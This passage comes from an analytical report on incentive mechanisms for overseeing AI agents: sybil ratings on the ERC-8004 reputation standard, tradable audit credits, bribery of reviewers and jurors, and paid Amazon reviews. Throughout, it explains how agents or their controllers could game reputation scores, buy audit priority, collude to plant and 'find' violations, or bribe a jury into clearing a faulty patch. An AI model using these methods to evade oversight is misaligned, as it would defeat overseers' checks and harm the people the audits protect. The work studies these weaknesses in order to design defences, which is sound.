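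| Reviewers flagged as sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A rating counts as having no evidence if the reviewer attached neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. The standard makes such evidence optional, so an honest reviewer may not have bothered to attach any. To check this, Xiong and colleagues looked at whether reviewers on Base had ever made the usual kind of payment between agents, to anyone, and found that only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid from a different account or used a free service, but it is unlikely that most of them were customers.

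The cost estimates come from a simple formula. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, clients trust agents whose average is at least τ, and no rating can exceed a ceiling of v. The number of top ratings needed to reach the threshold, rounded up, is

k = n × (τ − m) / (v − τ).

An agent with 10 ratings that average 80 needs 10 more ratings of 100 to reach a threshold of 90, because (800 + 1,000) / 20 = 90. At the median fee, the 10 new ratings cost 2.7 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum.

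ERC-8004 doesn't cap ratings at 100, so one rating of 190 would have the same effect. A single rating can also ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Even with a ceiling of 100, the median agent needs only one more top rating to reach 90, partly because most agents have very few ratings. An agent with 1,000 ratings that average 80 would need another 1,000 top ratings, which would cost $2.70 on Base or $55 on Ethereum. That is still cheap, but a thousand times the median cost.

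Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose income they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of one rating. The small sum suggests that there wasn't yet much to steal. The ratio doesn't show that buying a rating would be profitable, since the agents might have received the money whatever their scores.

### Are the flagged reviewers really one person?

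To count sybils, Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent currency to each reviewer's account, since a new blockchain account needs some to pay fees. They flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts, and combined sources across the three blockchains.

This rule could flag unrelated people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send cryptocurrency to thousands of customers from one account. Two strangers who used the same exchange would then share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they describe no exclusion for exchanges' ordinary accounts. They also don't test the rule on reviewers whose owners are known, so we don't know how many reviewers it flags wrongly. Recounting with known exchange accounts excluded as funders would be a useful check.

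The rule can also miss sybil accounts. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. Strangers using the same exchange would be unlikely to behave this way, but the rule ignores contracts, so it doesn't link the accounts. Xiong and colleagues found them through a separate search.

Their other cases suggest that the flagged ratings had more than one purpose. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and almost 90% of them gave a score of 100, which looks like promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there, and most of their scores were 70. Nobody would pay much for a score of 70, so these ratings may have come from an automated testing service or an attempt to make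 the market look busy.

The effect on scores supports the same conclusion. For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median score of these agents by 11 points, and by about 16 points among agents that offered a service. They lowered it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Only the Ethereum figures look like the result of a campaign to promote agents that clients might hire.

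These measurements of manufactured feedback don't show how much reputation anyone sold. The data contain no prices for accounts or ratings, and a bought rating looks the same as one that a controller gave its own agent. Xiong and colleagues also leave open whether the manipulation cost anyone money.

### What the standard expects of its users

ERC-8004's designers can reasonably reply that they never meant the raw average to be a sign of trust. Their specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to sybil attacks. The function that computes an average requires the caller to name the reviewers to include, and the designers expect other services to work out which reviewers are credible. On this view, $0.0027 is the cost of manipulating a number that no careful client would use.

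Naming the reviewers is in effect the defence that Cheng and Friedman's result calls for, since each client measures trust from its own starting point. It works for a client that already knows some good reviewers, but one that doesn't may name everyone who has rated the agent, which brings back the raw average. Xiong and colleagues report that, as of mid-2026, the services meant to help such clients did not yet exist.

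Filtering also can't make ratings comparable when they measure different things. The standard lets reviewers record anything from uptime to revenue under labels they choose, and even ratings with the same label can use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

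Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. Each label would have a fixed scale, and the contract would reject values outside it. Clients would see a median, or an average that leaves out extreme values, instead of the mean. With a median, an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to set the score freely. That protects agents with many honest ratings, but not the typical agent, which has only a few. The changes would also cap how much any one reviewer can contribute to a score; one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

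They would also tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify. Real verification would be an improvement, because reviewers can now claim whatever they like. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that came with a supposed proof of payment were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. But a controller can make real payments between its own accounts and lose only the fees. For the same reason, the recommendation to give more weight to reviewers who have spent more would do little to stop a controller with enough money.

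Two recommendations would make influence more expensive. Reviewers could deposit a stake, and the standard could limit the combined influence of accounts with the same funder. The limit would stop the cheapest attacks, but an attacker could avoid it by funding each account from a different source. If it also covered exchanges, thousands of an exchange's honest customers might have to share the influence of a single reviewer.

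## Spendable credits when an outside exchange opens

A manufactured reputation is useful only if clients believe it, but a credit buys the same thing whoever spends it, so someone who buys credits doesn't have to convince anyone. Designers therefore usually try to keep credits worthless outside the scheme. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), for example, defines credits as a currency with no outside value, which participants can't exchange, save or transfer.

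### Why equal budgets reveal needs

Suppose an overseer can audit only one agent's work each day and wants to choose the agent that needs it most. If it asks, every agent will say its case is urgent. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, cite a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980 about one-off choices among three or more options. If a rule for making these choices lets nobody gain by lying and never misses a chance to help someone without harming others, it amounts to picking a participant at random and doing what that participant wants, so it can't take urgency into account.

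Charging money gets around the theorem, but the slots then tend to go to whoever has the most money. Elokda and colleagues point to New York, where people fought over a congestion charge for decades, partly out of fear that it would hurt poorer drivers.

Credits get around the theorem differently, by relying on the choice being repeated. If every agent has the same limited budget, an agent that bids high for a routine audit today will have less to spend when it needs one badly. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) notes that universities already use artificial currencies to allocate places on courses, and that food banks and cloud computing platforms use them too.

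### Bid, pay, redistribute

A *karma economy* is a credit scheme that can run forever because it hands every payment back to the participants. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, describe the steps. Participants submit secret bids no larger than their balances. The highest bidder gets the resource and pays, either directly to the loser or into a pool that the system shares out among everyone. Each participant then has

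next balance = balance − payment + redistribution.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, illustrate this with two cars at a crossing, each with 9 credits. The purple car is in a hurry and bids 6, while the blue car bids 2. The purple car goes first and pays 6, and the system then gives each car a share of 3. The purple car ends up with 9 − 6 + 3 = 6 credits and the blue car with 9 + 3 = 12, which it can use when it is in a hurry.

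An experiment also tested the idea on 400 people recruited online. In groups of 20, participants started with 9 credits and played 50 rounds against random opponents, with a new private urgency in each round. About 90% scored higher than they would have if chance had allocated the resource, and most of the others had stopped bidding. Participants tended to bid too much when their need was low, but the scheme still worked. Participants could not trade credits, so the experiment supports only the closed version.

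### Turning a money auction into a credit auction

Economists know many auctions that use money and in which bidders do best by bidding truthfully. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) gives two general methods for turning a one-off auction of this kind into a repeated one that uses credits. As the number of rounds grows, the gain from lying and the loss in performance both shrink towards zero.

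The usual method, which *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) sets out for shared goods, gives each agent a fixed budget. In every round, the system runs the original auction and charges the winners in credits. Once an agent's budget is too low to cover the largest possible payment, the system treats all that agent's later bids as zero.

Suppose two agents compete for an audit slot in each of 600 rounds. The slot's value to each agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Honest bidders would each spend about 1.67 credits per round, so the overseer gives each agent 1,000 credits. An agent that doubles all its bids wins three quarters of the slots instead of half, but it spends twice as much and runs out after about 300 rounds. The slots it wins are worth about 1,375 to it, compared with 2,000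 if it had bid honestly.

If the agent could buy another 1,000 credits, it could keep doubling its bids until the end and win slots worth 2,750. Its honest rival would get slots worth about 1,000 instead of 2,000, so the budget discourages lying only if agents can't add to it.

The overseer also has to choose the right budget, which depends on how much agents value the slots. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) criticises the method for needing exact knowledge of these values. But according to the abstract of what appears to be an earlier version of the paper by Gorokh and colleagues, the system needs only samples of agents' values.

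### Paying for oversight in credits

A system can also pay agents in credits to check one another. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), agents post content on a website that forbids some of it, such as copyrighted images. Each post costs one token. The system asks for volunteers and picks one at random to check the post. The checker earns nothing if the post is acceptable and 1/b tokens if it finds a violation, where b is the share of posts that break the rules. If a fifth of posts break the rules, finding a violation earns five tokens, so a check earns one token on average.

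The system keeps the number of tokens constant by passing them between agents. The poster's token goes to a randomly chosen agent, and a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the checker's reward. Alechina and colleagues proved that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which each agent volunteers whenever its balance is below a threshold. If violations are accidental and a check always finds them, this equilibrium removes every violation.

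Checkers cannot catch every deliberate violation in equilibrium. If they did, nobody would break the rules, so checkers would earn nothing and stop checking, and breaking the rules would become worthwhile again. The system therefore waits until an agent submits a post, then decides at random whether to check it. If a forbidden post is worth κ to its author and an acceptable one is worth 1, the system checks with probability 1 − 1/κ. With κ = 4, it checks 75% of posts. A forbidden post gets through a quarter of the time, so on average it is worth 1, the same as an acceptable post.

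At that rate agents have no reason to prefer either kind of post, so the system also has to steer the violation rate. It compares the actual rate β with a small target β* and, when the two clearly differ, checks each post with probability 1 − β*/(βκ). If the target is 5% and the actual rate is 10%, the system checks 87.5% of posts, and a forbidden post is then worth only 0.5 on average. The target can't be zero, because checkers earn tokens only when they find something.

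In simulations, agents had two tokens each on average and volunteered whenever they had fewer than five. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one for a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far from the prediction. With 1,000 agents and a very unequal start, the distribution came close to the prediction within about five rounds per agent. All agents followed the threshold rule, so these results show that the tokens keep circulating but don't test whether agents would cheat.

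Alechina and colleagues argue that groups of agents can't gain by colluding either, partly because the public ledger has no procedure for lending a token. An exchange would remove that protection and let agents avoid paying rewards. If a reward is five tokens, the system selects payers only from agents that hold at least five. An agent that sold its tokens whenever it reached five would collect rewards and almost never pay any. A ring of such agents that supplied more than a fifth of the volunteers could even profit by planting forbidden posts for its own members to find, because each post costs one token and each find brings five. Without an exchange, the ring's members would be as likely to pay such a reward as to collect it.

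### Ten rounds with and without an exchange

Suppose two agents compete for one audit slot in each round. Agent A belongs to a small charity and agent B to a large bank. In every round, auditing one of them would prevent 9 units of harm to the public and auditing the other would prevent 1, and only the agents know which is which. Both start with 10 credits. The winner pays its bid to the loser, and the scheme continues after the tenth round, so leftover credits are still useful.

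While credits can't be traded for cash, each agent bids 4 when its need is high and 1 when its need is low. Once the owners can trade credits for cash, B bids 4 every time and buys more credits from A when it runs low.

| Round | Higher need | Closed: winner | Closed: balances (A / B) | Open: winner | Open: balances after the auction (A / B) | Open: balances after trade (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
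| Start | – | – | 10 / 10 | – | – | 10 / 10 |
| 1 | A | A | 6 / 14 | B | 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 |
| 2 | B | B | 10 / 10 | B | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
| 3 | B | B | 14 / 6 | B | 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 |
| 4 | A | A | 10 / 10 | B | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
| 5 | A | A | 6 / 14 | B | 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 |
| 6 | B | B | 10 / 10 | B | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
| 7 | B | B | 14 / 6 | B | 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 |
| 8 | A | A | 10 / 10 | B | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
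| 9 | B | B | 14 / 6 | B | 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 |
| 10 | A | A | 10 / 10 | B | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |

With closed credits, the slot always goes to the agent with the greater need, and the ten audits prevent 90 units of harm. Agents don't gain by exaggerating their need. If A bid 5 in round 2, it would win a slot worth 1 to it, but it would have only one credit left by round 5 and would have to toss a coin with B for a slot worth 9.

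Now suppose credits sell for $2 each. The charity would pay $1 to prevent a unit of harm, and the bank, which has far more money, would pay $20. B pays 4 credits, or $8, for a slot worth at least $20 to the bank. A needs 5 credits to outbid B, but the charity could sell those for $10, and even an urgent audit is worth only $9 to it. B therefore wins every round, and the audits prevent only 50 units of harm.

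Both owners gain from this trade. The charity sells 40 credits for $80 and gives up slots worth $45 to it. The bank pays $80 for five extra slots worth $100 to it. The trade hurts the people whom the missing audits would have protected. Both accounts end with 10 credits whether or not the owners trade, so an overseer that looked only at final balances would not detect the trade.

A could stop this by refusing to sell, because B would have only 2 credits left after two rounds. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) shows a more general protection of this kind, in which an agent can secure half of its ideal benefit without knowing what the others want or how they will bid. But this only helps an agent that wants the audits more than the cash.

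Elokda and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection to tradable permits for using roads. Drivers who give up their permits at least get paid, but wealthy drivers keep a lasting advantage in getting onto the road.

### When trade improves matters

With the same numbers, an exchange can also improve the outcome, depending on why one agent is willing to pay more than another. Suppose the bank offers 20 times as much because a fault in its software would do 20 times as much damage. The dollar amounts then measure harm prevented, and the audits are worth $945 in total when credits are closed and $1,000 when the owners trade.

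Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, make a strong case for letting agents pool their credits. In their model, agents do jobs for one another at a fixed price of one credit, and an agent without credits can't get others to work for it. Agents that pool their credits run out less often. Outsiders usually benefit too, because the group needs to earn less and leaves more paid work for them. Kash and colleagues call the effects of such collusion "almost entirely positive" as long as agents volunteer only for jobs they can do themselves.

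The argument works because the system exists to get useful jobs done, and any job that someone will pay for is a good one. Credits for oversight often buy something else, such as the right to challenge a reviewer's findings, and the agent that will pay most for a challenge may be the one with the most to hide. Selling credits to the highest bidder helps if the aim is to use a scarce resource efficiently and if wealth is unrelated to honesty. It is much riskier if agents can use credits to obstruct an investigation, or if overseers treat a large balance as a sign of good work.

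An overseer can also let agents trade the resource while keeping the credits closed. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for airlines when bad weather reduces an airport's capacity. If an airline is entitled to 2.5 slots and the price is 4 credits per slot, it pays 2 credits to take three slots or receives 2 credits for taking two. Slots can move to the airlines that value them most, and the credits are useful only for getting later slots. In simulations, total costs from delays and cancellations were lower under this system than under the usual method of holding flights on the ground.

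### Too few credits or too many

Even a closed currency can fail if the designer issues the wrong amount. Kash and colleagues retell the story of a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington, where parents paid one another with coupons worth half an hour each. When many couples wanted to save coupons, they went out less. This left fewer chances to earn coupons, so everyone tried even harder to save them. The co-op recovered after it issued more coupons, but it eventually issued so many that most couples felt rich and nobody wanted to babysit.

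In the model, adding credits helps at first because fewer agents are stuck without any. But beyond a critical amount, agents have so many credits that none will work for more, and the system suddenly crashes. In one example, the system worked almost as well as possible with an average of 9.5 credits per agent and crashed somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5. If a fifth of the agents each opened one extra account, it crashed at 9.5. Since the best amount is so close to the amount that causes a crash, a designer needs a good idea of how agents are behaving.

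Some agents hoard credits for their own sake, like players who pile up gold in an online game. Contributors to SETI@home, a project that used home computers to search for alien signals, sent in fake results to climb its rankings, although the points bought nothing. Hoarders hurt everyone else by taking credits out of circulation, but they also prevent a complete crash because they are always willing to work for more.

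When credits have an outside price, agents that expect it to rise will hoard them, and an overseer who sees too little spending may issue more. If the price then falls, agents may spend their savings all at once, and the extra credits could push the system past its critical point. Kim and colleagues point out that new credits also reduce what agents that didn't trade can buy, because their balances stay the same while their share of the total shrinks.

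Letting the price of a job move freely could prevent the crash, because the price would rise with the supply of credits. But Kash and colleagues warn that free prices can bring speculation, booms and busts.

### Loans and sales before leaving

Much of the benefit of pooling comes from letting an agent spend credits it hasn't earned yet. Kash and colleagues therefore suggest that a system could offer loans at interest, though it would have to stop borrowers from escaping their debts by opening new accounts.

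An outside exchange makes default more tempting. Suppose the system lends each new account up to 20 credits. In a closed scheme, a borrower who doesn't intend to repay can use the credits only for audits or challenges. If credits sell for $2 each, that borrower can sell all 20 for $40, abandon the account and repeat the process as long as a new account costs less than $40. Alechina and colleagues give newcomers no tokens, so nobody can spend a starting balance and rejoin under another name.

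Agents can also borrow privately by taking cash now in return for credits they expect to earn later. A reviewer that has sold next month's credits has little reason to check carefully that month, and the lender may have no way to make it do so.

Agents may also sell their credits just before they leave. As in Tadelis's market for names, the chance to sell gives a departing agent a reason to keep working. It makes the agent less likely to spend its last credits on pointless challenges.

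But these sales can leave too many credits in the system. Suppose 100 agents have 10 credits each, and the system deletes the balance of any agent that leaves. If ten agents leave without selling, the other 90 still have 10 credits each. If the ten first sell their credits to the others, the average rises to 11.1, which is above the critical point in Kash and colleagues' example. To correct this, the overseer could cut all balances in proportion, as Alechina and colleagues suggest when the number of agents changes. Buyers would then lose some of the credits they paid for, and agents that had bought none would lose credits too.

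### Sealed and permeable economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes similar problems on a much larger scale. A sandbox economy, in the paper's terms, is a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its *permeability* is how much it and the human economy affect each other. Agents in a sealed economy trade only with each other, in a currency that buys nothing elsewhere, while agents in a fully permeable one take part in the human economy.

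They also distinguish designed economies from ones that arise by accident. Unless something changes, they expect a vast and permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it. No single actor can prevent this, because permeability depends on what everyone does.

Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about harm that spreads beyond the agent economy, such as a sudden crash among fast-trading agents that damages human markets. They suggest that special currencies for agents could provide some insulation. They expect some exchange with ordinary money, because a completely sealed economy would be useless, but they want it regulated and perhaps supervised by humans. They also discuss a recommendation from research on local community currencies to ban exchange or cap it at a low level.

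They also propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency, so that users' agents can bid for computing power or data on equal terms. Their test of fairness, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. If cash counts as part of what each owner ends up with, the ten-round example passes this test with or without an exchange. The charity prefers its $80 to the bank's audits, and the bank prefers the audits. The test leaves out the people the audits protect, so an overseer can't rely on it alone.

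Their formal recommendations are broader:

- Lawmakers should be able to hold a group of cooperating agents liable as a single entity.
- Developers should adopt open standards that let agents find one another and trade across platforms.
- AI overseers should watch markets in real time, freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to people.
- Regulators should test small agent economies under supervision before allowing larger ones.
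- Governments should invest in training workers and strengthen the social safety net.

The call for open standards conflicts with the wish for insulation, because agents that can easily trade across platforms can also sell credits from one platform for money or favours on another. Designers of an oversight credit scheme may therefore need to keep it separate from these shared systems, even if the agents use them for other work.

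Even a perfectly enforced ban on transferring credits would not have protected the charity's audits. The bank could have paid the charity to stay out of the auctions, and credits would have left their accounts only through ordinary bids.

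## Paying for ratings and verdicts

The bank's payment to the charity is a bribe, but it changes no score in a way the rules forbid. Agents could sell many other kinds of conduct in the same way, such as a five-star rating, a jury vote or a decision not to report a fault. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, proved that very few useful rules would let an overseer ensure that such deals are never profitable.

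### Why responsive rules invite bribes

Suppose an overseer auctions one audit slot for money. Two agents submit secret bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the amount of the lower bid. The slot is worth $6 to agent A and $10 to agent B. Neither can gain by lying on its own, because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Together, they can do better than honest bidding in two ways.

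| | Winner | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | B | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| A bids zero | B | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| B bids zero | A | $6 | $0 | $6 |

If B pays A $3 to bid zero, A ends up with $3 and B with $7, and the overseer loses the $6 it would have received. If A instead pays B $5 to bid zero, A ends up with $1 and B with $5. Both still do better than by bidding honestly, but the slot goes to A, which values it less.

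*Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* analyses offers like these in auctions where bidders don't know each other's valuations, and finds that they can still lead to collusion and to the wrong winner. Such deals are fairly easy to enforce because a briber can often check whether its rival took part in the auction, and nobody has to rely on being paid afterwards.

Schummer calls a rule *bribe-proof* if no agent can gain by misreporting on its own and no agent can profitably pay another to misreport. Let uᵢ and uⱼ be the payoffs of agents i and j when i reports honestly, and uᵢ′ and uⱼ′ their payoffs when i lies. Agent j can bribe i with an amount b if

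uᵢ′ + b > uᵢ and uⱼ′ − b > uⱼ.

Some b satisfies both conditions exactly when the lie raises the pair's total payoff. In the auction, either agent's zero bid does so.

The theorem assumes that agents can pay each other and that an agent's payoff is the value it places on the outcome plus any money it receives. It also assumes that the number of possible outcomes is finite and that any possible set of valuations for an agent could change gradually into any other. Under these conditions, a rule is bribe-proof only if no agent's payoff ever depends on what another agent reports. Schummer reaches the same conclusion for infinitely many outcomes if valuations can change smoothly.

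The result is even stronger if agents' valuations can vary widely enough. Suppose that, for any valuations an agent has and any outcome, the agent could have valued that outcome more highly relative to all the others. Then the only bribe-proof rules are constant ones, which choose the same outcome and make the same payments whatever anyone reports.

The reason is easiest to see in a rule that approves or rejects a software update partly based on reviewer A's report. If A's preference shifts gradually from rejection to approval, at some point A must be indifferent between the results of its two possible reports. A payment of one cent would then determine which report A makes. B will pay the cent if it cares at all about the verdict, so the rule is safe only if B doesn't care.

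Under some rules, agents can't gain by paying each other for ratings, because their preferences are unusually limited. Suppose three reviewers rate a system's risk from 1 to 3, and the middle rating becomes the official one. The reviewers want official ratings of 1, 2.4 and 3, and each loses $1 for every point between the official rating and the one it wants. If they can use decimals, the official rating is 2.4. Raising it to 3 would cost the middle reviewer $0.60 and save the reviewer who wants a 3 the same amount, so the two have nothing to gain from a deal.

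If the scale allows only whole numbers, the official rating is 2. Changing it to 3 costs the middle reviewer only $0.20 and brings the other $1, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Even with decimals, the middle reviewer could be bribed if a point mattered less to it than to the reviewer who wants a 3. Real rating scales often have only a few steps, and reviewers rarely care equally about the result.

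Schummer also describes a more practical bribe-proof rule, for two people in neighbouring offices. One has an air conditioner whose noise does $1 of harm to the other, and must pay the neighbour $1 whenever it is on. The neighbour is then equally well off whether it is on or off, and so has no reason to pay for a different decision. To copy this rule, an overseer would have to compensate each interested agent exactly for every verdict, which requires knowing what the verdicts are worth to the agents outside the scheme.

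### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that a bribe would be profitable in at least one situation, but not how often such situations arise or how much money is involved. The agents must also trust each other to keep the bargain. The result still holds if transaction costs take most of each payment.

Agents must also know enough about each other. If B offers to pay any reviewer that switches from rejecting the update to approving it, a reviewer that always meant to approve it can pretend it had planned to reject it and take the money. Schummer discusses a result by Crémer (1996) on *Clarke–Groves mechanisms*, a family of rules that includes the auction above. When there are only two outcomes, some of these rules resist deals between two agents that don't know each other's valuations. Groups of three can still profit from a deal, although two of the three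 can always gain by cheating on it.

AI agents might find it easier to prove what they are selling. The selling agent's controller could run the agent on the case and show the buyer its honest report before replacing that report. But the controller might fake the demonstration.

The overseer in Schummer's model has only the agents' reports as evidence. If an overseer can sometimes establish the truth, it can punish false reports, which makes them more expensive to buy. The theorem is most worrying for judgements that nobody else will check, which oversight schemes often give to a jury.

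### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

When an overseer can't check a verdict, it may reward jurors for voting with the majority, as Johnson's protocol does. Each juror is supposed to vote honestly because it expects the others to. As with peer prediction, however, jurors earn the same reward if they agree on a wrong answer.

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a way to bribe jurors into voting for a wrong answer. Andrew Miller had devised it against SchellingCoin, a proposed blockchain voting scheme. The briber promises to pay jurors who vote for the wrong answer, but only if that answer loses. The payment is slightly more than the reward they would miss by being in the minority.

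Suppose a patch contains a fault, and three jurors must decide whether it does. A juror earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The patch's author promises to pay 11 to each juror who votes "no fault" if the jury still finds a fault. The table shows what one juror receives in total.

| How the other two vote | No bribe: vote "fault" | No bribe: vote "no fault" | With the promise: vote "fault" | With the promise: vote "no fault" |
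|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "fault" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| One each way | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both "no fault" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the promise in place, a juror never does worse by voting "no fault" and sometimes does better. If all three reason this way, they clear the patch unanimously. Each collects 10 from the overseer, and the author pays nothing.

The success and cost of a bribe depend heavily on the condition for paying it. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes a *guided* bribe, which a participant receives for following instructions, from an *effective* bribe, which is paid only if the attack succeeds. On the jury above, a guided bribe of 11 per juror would work but cost 33 in total. An effective bribe might fail, because a juror that expected the others to vote "fault" would get neither the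 reward nor the bribe by dissenting alone, and so would still vote with them. Miller's version works better because it insures each juror against being outvoted.

The jurors could in theory use the offer against the author. If exactly one of them voted "no fault", that juror would receive 11, the other two would receive 10 each and the verdict would be correct. But neither honest juror would gain by staying honest, and either would receive nothing if the other changed its vote. Buterin considers a version of this plan for large groups, in which just over half vote for the truth, and concludes that members would abandon it for a similar reason.

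### What a failed attempt costs

The author offering the bribes has to pay if the attack fails. On a three-member jury the bill can't exceed 11, because a second vote for "no fault" would decide the verdict. On a jury of 101, up to 50 jurors could vote "no fault" and still lose, so the bill could reach 550. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* describes a failed attack as potentially catastrophic for the briber, and predicts that some jurors will vote honestly whatever the offer, on principle or because they never hear about it.

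Jurors must also believe the promise. Buterin suggests that a briber could use a trusted intermediary or a blockchain program that pays automatically. Since a successful briber gets all the money back, the attack mainly requires enough money to make the promise credible, and a rich briber can reuse the same funds to attack one verdict after another.

If a juror in the minority also loses a deposit of 100, the author must promise more than 110 instead of more than 10. Buterin thinks this may be enough in practice if nobody can afford an attack on that scale. But a deposit also makes honesty riskier once the jurors start to believe the promise, because an honest juror that expects the other two to give in also expects to lose 100 by voting "fault".

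Buterin also considers having a later jury decide who earned the reward, with another jury judging that one, and so on. The briber would then have to corrupt every later round. But if jurors expect the briber to win some future round by paying everyone, they have a reason to vote its way in the round before that, and so on back to the first. Corrupting thousands of rounds therefore costs little more than corrupting one.

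Adding jurors doesn't always help either. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* studies bribes to miners, the people who run a blockchain's computers. Each small miner has little effect on whether an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others. The same reasoning should apply to jurors who care about the verdict. If a juror would lose 100 from a false verdict and its vote has a 1% chance of being decisive, selling that vote adds only 1 to its expected loss from a false verdict. On a small jury, its vote would be decisive more often, so it would ask for a larger bribe.

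This attack may be less of a threat in practice than in theory. Buterin pointed out that bitcoin mining rewards agreement in much the same way and had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt they would win. The payoff table also assumes that jurors care only about money, which may be true of an AI agent's controller even if it isn't true of the agent.

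### The trade in five-star reviews

Sellers on shopping websites have paid for reviews for years. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had assistants join these groups and record which products sellers were promoting. Over nine months they identified about 1,500 products and followed their ratings, prices and sales on Amazon.

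In 2020, the researchers found an average of 23 such groups a day. Each group had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, although some people and requests appeared in more than one group. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

A typical deal worked as follows:

1. The seller posted a picture of the product and arranged the deal by private message.
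2. The reviewer searched for the product on Amazon using keywords from the seller and bought it at full price. Sellers avoided sending a direct link because it might have alerted Amazon.
3. The reviewer waited about ten days and posted a detailed five-star review, often with photos.
4. The seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

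Unlike sybil reviewers, these reviewers were separate people with their own review histories. They had bought the products, so Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases. A rule that ties ratings to payments, like the one Xiong and colleagues recommend for AI agents, would not have stopped this trade. The purchases did make each rating far more expensive than on the blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied, because the seller had to give away a product for each one.

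The reviews had a quick effect. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a summary of their work, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report that the number of reviews per week nearly doubled after recruiting began. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so those figures alone don't show that the reviews caused the extra sales. In mid-March 2020, Amazon suddenly deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Some sellers happened to recruit reviewers just before or during this purge, so they got little benefit. By comparing their products with those of sellers who had recruited at other times, He and colleagues estimated that bought reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

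The average rating fell back within two to four weeks, but products kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for longer. Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. An overseer that uses ratings to decide which agents get work could face the same problem. An agent with bought ratings may be offered more jobs, and deleting the ratings later won't undo what it gained from them.

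### Whether good sellers buy reviews too

Some economists have argued that buying reviews could help customers. A good new product has no ratings, so its seller might buy a few to attract the first customers and then rely on honest praise. If good sellers gained more from this than bad ones, a bought review would work much like an advertisement. Sherry He and colleagues found some support for this at first, since products whose sellers bought reviews already had slightly higher ratings than similar products.

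Later ratings and reviews suggest that most of the products were poor. When the sellers stopped recruiting, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in eight weeks, and sales dropped too. Ratings were bound to fall somewhat once the paid five-star reviews stopped, but one-star reviews also made up a larger share than before the sellers started buying reviews, and they contained more complaints about quality. New products showed the same pattern. He and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are an imperfect measure of harm to customers, but their findings fit Tadelis's conclusion that an overseer can't expect only good agents to buy good names.

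Brokers still sell Amazon and Google reviews through Facebook and specialised websites, using both people and bots, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. The brokers have kept adapting as platforms have improved their detection. Honest sellers lose customers to rivals with bought ratings, which tempts them to buy reviews too.

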